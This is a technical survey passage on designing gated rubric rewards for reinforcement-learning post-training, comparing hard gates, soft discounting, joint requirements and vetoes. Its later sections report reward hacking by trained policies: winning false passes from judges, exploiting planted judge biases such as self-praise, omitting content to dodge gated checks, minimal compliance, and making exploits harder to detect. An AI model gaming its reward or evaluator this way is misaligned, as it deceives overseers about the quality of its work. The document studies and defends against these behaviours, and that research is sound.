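Giving later gates more reward reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. When all gates have the same pass rate, the incentives are equal only if the last gate carries the entire reward. The policy is then rewarded only for passing every gate, which happens rarely. The designer therefore has to choose between frequent rewards that favour the early gates and rare rewards that give every gate an equal incentive.

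This also changes the advice on ordering. For accepting or rejecting outputs, putting the hardest gate first usually requires the fewest judge requests. But with three independent gates that have pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that order gives all eight responses in a group zero reward 43% of the time. With the easiest gate first, all eight rewards are identical in only about 0.2% of groups. Putting the hardest gate first can therefore waste far more compute on generating responses than it saves on judging them.

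### Discounting credit instead of removing it

Lv and colleagues designed a softer gate, called GEAR, to address false credit among questions that depend on one another. False credit arises when a question adds or subtracts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is not met. A response may earn points for using evidence well when it has the facts wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical caveat when it gave no medical advice. This can happen even when all the judge's answers are correct, because they are added up as if they were independent.

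GEAR starts from the judge's probability of "yes" to a question, p, and discounts it for each prerequisite that looks doubtful:

q = p × Π [q′ + (1 − q′)λ]

Here q′ is the discounted probability for a prerequisite, Π multiplies the brackets for all the question's prerequisites, and λ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions of applicability. The reward is then an ordinary weighted sum, with q in place of p.

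In one example, a reply should explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, then conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause of the problem. The explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion, with λ set to 0.2. If the judge gives the conclusion a probability of 0.9 and the explanation 0.1, the conclusion counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. A flat sum would count it as 0.9 and a hard gate as 0. If the judge gives the explanation 0.5 instead, the conclusion counts as 0.54. Setting every λ to 1 gives the flat sum, and setting every λ to 0 with yes-or-no answers gives hard gates.

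GEAR gives an inapplicable bonus question no credit but, contrary to usual practice, leaves its weight in the denominator. When applicability depends only on the prompt, this affects all eight responses equally and so has no effect under GRPO. When applicability depends on the response, as in the earlier drug-dose example, a good response can lose points.

A model worked out the dependencies in advance from each prompt and rubric, without seeing any responses. The medical rubrics averaged 11.5 questions and 10.9 dependencies. Lv and colleagues then trained two small policies on medical, writing and legal prompts, changing only the scoring rule. They did each training run three times and had a larger, separate judge score the results.

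| Scoring rule | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR scored highest on all three benchmarks with both policies, by margins several times the variation between runs. Hard gates scored lower than the flat sum on all three. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used each benchmark's own evaluation method, with other judges.

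The gain depends on sensible dependencies. When the researchers rewired them at random, the Qwen policy scored 65.6, slightly below the flat sum, so discounting arbitrary questions doesn't help. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to write each condition into the text of the dependent question and keep the flat sum. This gave a score of 69.9, recovering more than half of the gain. A designer who doesn't want to maintain a dependency graph could start there.

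#### Leakage and preservation

Two further measures help explain why the hard gates did badly. Leakage is the average share of a rubric's total weight that a question still contributes when the judge supports it but not its prerequisite. Preservation is the share of a question's credit that remains when the judge supports both the question and its prerequisite.

| Scoring rule | Leakage | Preservation |
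|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.092 | 1.00 |
| Hard gates | 0 | 0.19 |
| GEAR | 0.003 | 0.27 |

Hard gates stopped all the false credit but also removed about four fifths of the credit that looked legitimate. This is surprising because the judge had supported the prerequisite in each of these cases. Probably another prerequisite failed, or the supported one had a failed prerequisite of its own. With nearly one dependency per question, a single "no" can remove the credit for much of a rubric.

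GEAR preserved little more by this measure. It looked much better on 300 human-labelled cases, where it preserved 0.65 of the legitimate credit, compared with 0.23 for hard gates. Leakage on those cases was 0.010 for GEAR and 0.082 for the flat sum.

Hard gates may have done much of their damage by treating a judge's hesitant "no" as certain. Strong discounting alone does not seem to explain the damage. When Lv and colleagues strengthened GEAR's discounts until a failed weak prerequisite left 13% of the credit and a failed strong one left almost none, the Qwen policy still scored 68.0, higher than with the flat sum. The hard gates discounted slightly more than this, but they also replaced the judge's probabilities with yes-or-no decisions.

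*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep the probabilities. It reports how often a rubric score ranked a whole group of responses correctly by the number of requirements each response truly met. With one small judge on one dataset, summed probabilities ranked 74.6% of groups correctly, while summed yes-or-no verdicts ranked only 31.4% correctly, partly because the verdicts produced many ties.

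The same study found that judges separate good from bad responses much more sharply on some criteria than on others. A soft gate has less effect when the judge is unsure whether a response meets the prerequisite. Suppose the judge's probability for a strong prerequisite is 0.95 when a response meets it and 0.05 when it doesn't. The later question then keeps 96% of its credit in the first case and 24% in the second. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it keeps 68% and 52%. Before relying on a soft gate, a designer should check the gap between the judge's average probabilities for responses that meet the prerequisite and responses that don't.

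#### What people checked

Two annotators reviewed 180 of the dependencies and accepted 91.7% as real. The model had chosen the right type for 87.3% of those. The audit didn't look for dependencies that the model had missed. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the GEAR policy's response to the flat-sum policy's in 72.9% of the pairs where they had a preference (95% interval 66.7% to 78.3%). They judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, and Lv and colleagues note that this is no substitute for experts checking the facts. The comparison did not include the hard-gated policy.

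### Requirements that must hold together

The edits to clinical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, described at the start, suggested that a flat sum would reward padding. To test this, the researchers trained policies from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness on new ones. Coverage is the flat-sum score on each prompt's own detailed rubric, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

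When the policy was trained on the flat sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

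A flat sum gives a requirement the same reward however hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the right decision about urgency. A joint requirement scores only when every part is met, so progress on one part is rewarded in proportion to the chance that all the others hold. In a group of five parts, if the other four each hold half the time, that chance is 0.5⁴, and the part's reward is 6% of the group's weight, compared with 20% under an equally weighted flat sum. If the other four each hold 90% of the time, it is 66%. The joint requirement gives the larger reward only when the other parts each hold more than about two thirds of the time, so it favours finishing a nearly complete group over meeting a few parts of several groups.

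The full method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, the workup, and where the patient should go. Each group becomes a short paragraph with a failure clause, such as one that voids the group if the reply delays urgent care. The groups' scores then add up in the usual way. These are the results for three training runs of each version:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
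|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Flat sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

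Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness with no loss of coverage. Other changes recovered much less. Halving the maximum response length gave an appropriateness score of 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria while cutting the weight of trivial ones gave 25.3. The heartburn example showed the same limit of reweighting.

But partial credit for each group, on a four-level scale, did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did a single overall score for the original checklist, which involves no gates. The table therefore doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring caused the improvement, and the researchers don't claim that it is better. In the versions that worked, the judge considers several criteria together instead of giving credit for each one separately.

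Rare rewards left the single-group version of ProRubric with less to learn from. In 63% to 66% of its sampled groups of responses, every response got the same reward, which gave no training signal, and its coverage was the lowest of the ProRubric versions. It still matched the other versions on appropriateness, for which learning from about a third of the prompts was enough.

None of these rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its responses averaged 9,800 characters. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 48.0 but lowered coverage to 30.5. The flat sum with the same penalty reached only 27.9 and 27.7 on the two measures, so the penalty was not a substitute for grouping.

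Reinforcement learning may not be necessary. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on published example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the overall medical rubric score matched ProRubric's. But that model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. The fine-tuned model also learned from other writers' answers, so this isn't a direct test of the scoring rule.

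The effect of flat sums varied by subject. On a common set of general criteria, they lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without changing their wording and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

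All these appropriateness scores come from an AI judge. On a set of responses labelled by physicians, the judge agreed with them nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). A judge from another company also ranked the flat-sum policy last, but scored the word-for-word groups slightly higher than ProRubric. The evidence is therefore stronger for grouping the criteria than for rewriting them.

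### Why the two studies disagree

Hard gates lost to the flat sum in one study, and joint requirements beat it in the other.

| | Lv and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
|---|---|---|
| What one failure removes | credit for every question that depends on it | credit for its own group |
| Who combines the verdicts | a formula, from separate answers | the judge, in one verdict per group |
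| Main measure | rubric score on new prompts | clinicians' criteria kept out of training |
| Hard rule compared with flat sum | −2.4 | +8.9, and +1.7 on coverage |

The studies gated different things. The hard gates enforced every dependency in the graph, including weak prerequisites, where by definition a response can deserve credit on the later question even if it fails the earlier one. For example, one dependency links identifying a likely muscle strain to suggesting warm compresses. A response can usefully suggest the compresses without naming the strain, but a hard gate gives it no credit for the suggestion. Failures could also pass down a chain of dependencies. In the joint groups, a response that failed a question lost credit for only that question's group.

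Whether a formula or a judge combined the criteria probably matters as much. The formula took separate answers from a small judge and applied every "no" without exception, so one false fail could remove the credit for several good answers. The other study's judge read a whole group of criteria and gave a single verdict. It was told to require all of them, but a judge reading a paragraph may overlook a trivial omission that a formula would penalize.

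The single-group version provides weak evidence that this happened. Its paragraph condensed a checklist that typically had 20 to 30 items. If a policy met each of 25 independent requirements 80% of the time, a strict rule would leave 97% of groups of eight with no reward. In practice, about two thirds of groups had identical rewards, though the difference could also arise because the criteria are related.

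The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Lv and colleagues evaluated the policies mainly with rubric scores, and the medical score is a flat sum, which favors a policy trained on that sum. A hard-gated policy might have done better on criteria kept out of training. But joint groups also raised coverage slightly, so the two studies differ even on similar measures. The studies also used different policies, judges and training data.

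One experiment would distinguish between most of these explanations. It would keep the same groups of criteria, but have the judge answer each criterion separately and then multiply the answers with a formula. Comparing a policy trained on the resulting score with one trained on a single verdict per group would show whether the strict formula or the structure of the gates caused the damage. Neither study ran this experiment. Until someone does, it is safer to use joint requirements for small groups of criteria that belong together, and to discount weaker dependencies instead of enforcing them.

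### Putting a veto over partial credit

A designer can score ordinary merits with a flat sum and add a veto that cancels it. HealthCraft and *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, both use this kind of reward. A response earns weighted partial credit for each requirement it meets, but a confirmed instance of a listed pitfall cancels that credit and any credit for a correct final answer.

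Yu and colleagues divide the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. A response receives the weighted sum of its criterion scores only if it fails no essential criterion and partly meets at most one. Before training, they sampled eight responses to each question and kept only the questions where at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut one dataset from 38,870 questions to 9,551. The filter removes questions that the model already answers reliably, which would produce groups of identical rewards, but it keeps questions where every response fails, which are just as uninformative under a strict veto.

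Part of their formula helps with that second kind. They rescale the scores on each criterion within a group of responses, so that one mistake and ten mistakes don't get almost the same score. If all eight responses fall short of the threshold on an essential criterion but by different amounts, the rescaling gives the best of them exactly 0.5. That counts as partly met, so the response can pass the veto and the group still provides a training signal. But this makes the veto relative, so a response that failed by the original standard can earn a reward.

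Policies trained with this method beat ones trained only on the correctness of the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. The method changed several things at once, so these results don't isolate the veto's contribution.

A veto can also make a reward negative. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events and had a judge score each stage of its research from 0 to 1. A fatal error, such as a fabricated fact or an invalid probability, sets the reward for that stage to −1, so fabrication receives a lower reward than honest research that scores 0.

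In GRPO, the larger penalty adds less deterrence than one might expect. Take a group with seven valid responses scoring 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.90, and one that triggers the veto:

| Reward after a veto | Advantage of the vetoed response | Gap between best and worst valid responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.48 | 1.13 |
| −1 | −2.61 | 0.51 |

The vetoed response gets almost the same advantage with or without the penalty, because GRPO divides by the group's spread and the penalty widens it. The penalty mainly halves the difference in advantage between the best and worst valid responses, so the policy learns less about ordinary quality from that group. A penalty of −1 makes more sense when valid responses often score near 0, because the policy would otherwise lose little by fabricating.

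### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of adding a gate after a flat sum had failed. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Software, not an AI judge, computed the reward. It gave up to one point for F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and added points for basing the answer on the retrieved text. It subtracted points for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands.

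Each part of the score counted whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,300, the responses became too long and training collapsed. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent a second collapse.

Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour score by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

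reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behaviour

Here σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−F1)). The multiplier is 0.73 for a perfect answer and 0.31 when F1 is 0.5. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so the policy can no longer earn points for such an answer by sourcing it well.

Verma argues that a hard gate would make updates unstable because it is discontinuous, and that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward, so differentiability isn't an advantage here. The smooth gate helps because it distinguishes near misses from complete failures, so fewer groups have identical rewards.

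Because the formula includes penalties in the behaviour score, the gate also removes them when an answer is completely wrong. Such an answer scores 0 whether it comes after one search or after twelve redundant ones. A designer who wants to discourage waste in every case should leave the penalties outside the gate, though a policy that seldom succeeds may then learn to stop searching.

The evidence for the gate is limited. Performance declined in a run without it, and a run with F1 alone collapsed into excessive searching, but several tests of individual parts never finished. On a common comparison, the final model beat a published 3-billion-parameter system on two of six benchmarks but had a lower average score, 28.2% compared with 33.9%. Two later evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them.

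The account's most useful warning is that a correctness gate, though it can protect a capable policy from bad incentives, can leave a weak one with no incentives at a cold start. The gate shapes behaviour only on responses that are at least partly correct. If a policy answers a question correctly 2% of the time and its other responses have no overlap with the answer, 85% of groups of eight contain no success. All eight responses then earn 0, however well or badly the policy searched. Without the gate, those groups would have taught it to search and use what it found, which might have led to its first correct answers.

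Verma suggests fine-tuning on good examples first, giving partial credit for correctness, or starting with easier questions. A designer can check before training whether any of this is necessary by sampling eight responses to each of a few hundred training prompts and counting the groups whose rewards are all the same. If most of them are all zeros, the policy isn't ready for the gate. The count is worth repeating during training, because groups of identical rewards return when the prompts have become too easy and the policy passes nearly everything.

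## How trained models exploit gated rubrics

A policy that can't earn a gated reward by doing the task well may find another way to get it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Gates change which shortcuts raise the score, and they make five in particular possible.

| Route | Status |
|---|---|
| Winning a false pass at the gate that unlocks the most credit | False passes observed in training with flat sums; the extra pull of a gate is inferred |
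| Leaving out content that would trigger an applicability gate | Inferred from the scoring formula |
| Satisfying safety vetoes by doing little | Observed as an outcome, but the cause is uncertain |
| Settling just above a threshold | Observed |
| Neglecting everything behind a gate that rarely opens | Inferred from the scoring formula |

### Winning a false pass

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from false passes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science prompts, with flat sums as rewards. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses to 300 test prompts.

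The researchers then looked at the newly credited criteria, which the training judge passed at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

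The rise in the share of wrong credits is better evidence of hacking than its level, because criteria that flip from "no" to "yes" between two checkpoints include many borderline ones, and false passes would be common among these even if the policy had learned nothing. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits and the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in wrong credits, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

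The panel can also be wrong. On responses that medical experts had labelled, the strong training judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct.

A model sorted all 53,447 wrong credits into three types:

- In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. Most of these were cases where the criterion required A and B and the response had only one of them, which made up 32.9% of all wrong credits and was the largest subtype.
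- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the response had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The grading prompt already told both judges to answer "no" if any part of a criterion was missing, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to solve the problem.

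Gates that pack several conditions into one question can be easier to exploit. If the conditions are separate questions, a reply gets through only if the judge wrongly passes it on every condition it fails, but each added question also fails more good replies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a single verdict for each joint group and still trained a better policy than a flat sum did, so compound questions may be acceptable for ordinary merits, but separate questions are safer for a veto.

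### What a false pass is worth at a gate

Mahmoud and colleagues used flat sums rather than gates, so their results show that policies gain false passes, but not that policies learn to get them at gates specifically. GRPO's arithmetic suggests that policies would.

Suppose a rubric has a gate and five later questions, all weighted equally, and eight responses to a prompt all deserve to fail the gate. Two of them satisfy two of the later questions, four satisfy three, and two satisfy four. The judge wrongly passes one of the responses that satisfy three. Under a flat sum, that response gets an advantage of 1.12, the same as the two that satisfy four. If failing the gate removes all credit, the other seven responses score 0 and the wrongly passed response gets the maximum advantage, 2.65. The update then reinforces whatever distinguished that response, which may be a phrase that misled the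 judge.

A better judge reduces this risk but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. After a policy's medical training with the strong judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred its responses to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

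The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain, and only 8.6% on correctness and things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this imbalance fits the pattern of gains and losses, though they did not test whether changing it would help. Adding gates to such a rubric wouldn't fix the problem unless some of them checked for the faults the rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair such defects before training, because countermeasures applied during training leave them in place.

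The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write those responses without the rubric. This gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run) and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward was still rising at the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop.

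### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response normally and a second checks for a chosen feature. The reward is the normal score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of prompts with each of four features. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting at these steps:

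| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | no hacking | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A specific format | 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy found a feature sooner when the feature was already more strongly linked to success. This pattern held within every set of prompts, but each set had only three runs. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high among successful responses as among unsuccessful ones. For the features that the policy found earlier, the odds were roughly equal in the two groups.

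Hacking also damaged the policy. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

CHERRL's bonus is additive, so any response can receive it. At a gate, the same bias would be worth all the credit the gate unlocks. A policy would probably find it sooner, especially if the feature the judge favors often accompanies real success. For example, a judge that treats a list of references as proof that the sources support a claim has a dangerous bias, because good answers often have references.

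A designer can check for such shortcuts by asking a second question at each gate. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge decides whether an ordinary grader would pass the response on a criterion, and then whether the response still deserves a pass if text aimed at the grader is ignored. Such text includes claims that the response is complete, and plans that list what an answer should cover without covering it. If the gap between the two pass rates grows during training, the policy is probably learning to write text that sways the judge.

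Comparing early and late responses also helps detect hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the two judges' separate scores. It found hacking in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

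### Getting past a gate by doing less

An applicability gate can reward a policy for leaving something out. Suppose a medical reply satisfies four of five ordinary questions, and recommending a drug would trigger three more, about dose, interactions and allergies. If the policy satisfies each of these half the time, recommending the drug gives an expected score of 5.5/8, or 0.69, while recommending no drug gives 4/5, or 0.80. The policy scores higher by omitting the recommendation whenever its pass rate on the extra questions is lower than on the rest.

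Ratios create a similar incentive. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models for backtesting, or testing forecasts on past events. One of its gates multiplies the reward by the share of the model's listed evidence items that the model cites in its reasoning, so a model that lists one item and cites it gets full marks at this gate. Another gate is meant to discourage the model from settling on a fixed, minimal number of items.

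Doing little can also satisfy safety vetoes, as with HealthCraft's criteria for restraint. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained tool-using agents to avoid harmful actions and compared several training methods. These are the results for one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with risk averaged over four safety benchmarks:

| Training | Average risk | Score on ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
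| Preferred and rejected pairs of responses | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Reward from a separate safety model | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Reward from simple rules | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

The three lowest risk figures belong to models that could no longer use tools. They mostly repeated text or failed to issue a tool call, and each method failed the same way in all three training runs. An evaluator who looked only at safety would have chosen one of these models.

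The simple rules gave full reward for refusing a harmful task without calling a tool, and 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful. An agent that always refused would have earned full reward on 85% of the training tasks. But two Qwen models trained with the same rules kept most of their ability to use tools, so the rules alone don't explain the collapse.

A yes-or-no gate rewards a model for doing just enough to pass, because further improvement on that question earns nothing after a "yes". *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists exploits that its researchers caught during training. One is "minimal compliance", such as mentioning a required character's name once and never again, and another is covering only the easy parts of a requirement. A designer who wants more than the minimum has to reward it elsewhere.

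The fifth route follows from the cold-start problem that Verma describes and involves no trick. If 2% of responses pass a gate, better work on the later criteria raises the expected reward by only a fiftieth as much as it would without the gate, and worse work lowers it by just as little. The policy may therefore lose skills that it had before training. TEMPO lets a response with no citations keep 20% of its reward, so its citation gate never closes completely. This floor preserves some incentive to do well on the later criteria, but it also rewards responses that lack citations.

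### What a veto changes

Suppose an honest response scores 0.6, and an exploit would raise that to 0.9. In a flat sum, a 0.1-weight criterion against the exploit wouldn't deter it, because the policy would lose 0.1 and gain 0.3. A veto removes that trade-off, since high scores on other criteria can't make up for a detected exploit.

But the policy can still profit from exploits that the judge misses. If the judge misses the exploit with probability q, its expected reward under the veto is 0.9q. The exploit pays when

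0.9q > 0.6

or when q is above 0.67. Most judges are better than that. On a hard task where honest responses score only 0.05, however, the exploit pays once q passes about 0.06. The same veto with the same judge can therefore deter cheating on easy prompts and fail to deter it on hard ones.

The veto also makes the reward depend more heavily on one verdict. Hiding the exploit from the judge adds 0.9 to the reward under the veto, compared with 0.1 in the flat sum. A policy that has found a profitable exploit has nine times as much to gain from making it harder to detect, so q may rise during training. A designer should therefore measure the false-pass rate at each veto repeatedly during training, using the current policy's responses.

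### Adding vetoes as exploits appear

CARE looks for exploits during training and adds vetoes against them. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a reference response in advance. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the reference. If the policy has satisfied a criterion by cheating, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a constraint against the cheat, and breaking the constraint sets the whole reward to zero. If the judge finds no cheating, it looks for the biggest difference in quality between the two responses and sharpens the rubric to reflect it.

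In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast. The rubric required "a script", and the policy returned Python code. CARE added a constraint requiring a broadcast script rather than a programming script.

Li and colleagues tested the veto in a version of CARE that only repairs exploits:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, flat sum | 2.0 | 81.2 |
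| Exploit constraints averaged into the score | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Exploit constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Vetoes, but no reference response | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Both benchmarks test how well a model handles users' instructions. Vetoes beat averaging on both, though the margins are small and each partial version appears to have had only one training run. Much of full CARE's advantage on Arena-Hard came from sharpening the criteria.

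On InfoBench, the reference response mattered more than the veto, and without the reference the score fell below that of the fixed rubric. Two frontier models checked whether CARE had correctly identified exploits and added suitable constraints. Both agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with a reference, but only 65.3% of those made without one. Unreliable detection can be worse than none, because an incorrect veto removes all the reward from a good response.

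CARE made each training step take 41% longer. A revised rubric also has no effect until its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. And CARE needs a trustworthy reference response for every prompt, which a designer may not have for tasks that current models can't do.

### Cancelling gains without paying for compliance

If a policy earns points for passing a check for an exploit, it can start optimizing for the check. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a veto that avoids this. The researchers trained image generators partly on a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The generators learned to add garbled text and to make images look like photographs even when the user had requested another style, so the researchers added detectors for both faults.

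Their veto is one-sided. Let z be an image's preference score, with the average set to 0, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score is

z − v × max(z, 0)

If an image has a fault, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.4 stays the same. Images without faults keep their scores and earn no bonus. The veto does not affect the separate rewards for following the prompt.

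The researchers compared this with adding the detectors' verdicts as an ordinary reward. The table gives the trained FLUX.2 model's win rate against the untrained one, with each of two preference models supplying the reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the comparisons.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Additive reward for compliance | 0.526 | 0.419 |
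| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

The one-sided veto was much better than the additive reward but no better than having no detectors. It changed the kinds of wins, with clean text accounting for 9% of them, up from 3%, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16%, up from 9%. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best results, with win rates of 0.660 and 0.626. All of these results come from single training runs.

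The additive version may have failed because of its scale. If only 5% of images have a fault and the researchers standardized this reward as they did the others, a fault would put an image 4.4 standard deviations below average and outweigh the other rewards. The one-sided veto never subtracts more than the image gained from the preference model, but it doesn't penalize faults in images that already score below average.

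Ban and colleagues also decide in advance, from the prompt alone, whether each detector applies, so the policy can't switch off a check by changing its output. Applying the detectors only to relevant prompts raised the win rate from 0.559 to 0.635 with the Arena preference model, but made almost no difference with PickScore. Like the relevance ratings in *Health-SCORE*, the method can't handle questions whose relevance depends on the response.

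### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria out of the reward at each step, to try to keep any single criterion from becoming a stable target. It scores all responses to the prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still answers every question, so the method adds no requests.

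They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to new benchmarks. These are the stronger model's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
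| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because at least one usually remains. If three criteria check the same thing and each is independently dropped with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, which further improved results in both subjects at every model size.

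Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's responses. In medicine, it scored 27.0, while the ordinary flat sum scored 28.2. Concentrating the reward on a few criteria seems to have made hacking worse, which is a concern for gates because they also concentrate the reward.

All these experiments used flat sums, and dropout doesn't carry over directly to gated rubrics. If training dropped a veto half the time, the policy would earn full reward for the forbidden behaviour on half the steps. Dropping a prerequisite but keeping the questions that depend on it would restore the false credit that the gate was meant to prevent. A designer could instead drop ordinary questions at random and keep the vetoes, or drop a prerequisite and its dependent questions together. Neither would reduce the optimisation pressure on the vetoes.

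### Requiring a complete response first

RUBAS begins with a gate that applies the rubric only to finished runs. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing gets a fixed reward of −0.5, while rubric scores range from −1 to 1. RUBAS also subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the final response has no reasoning, because a policy might omit reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety checks.

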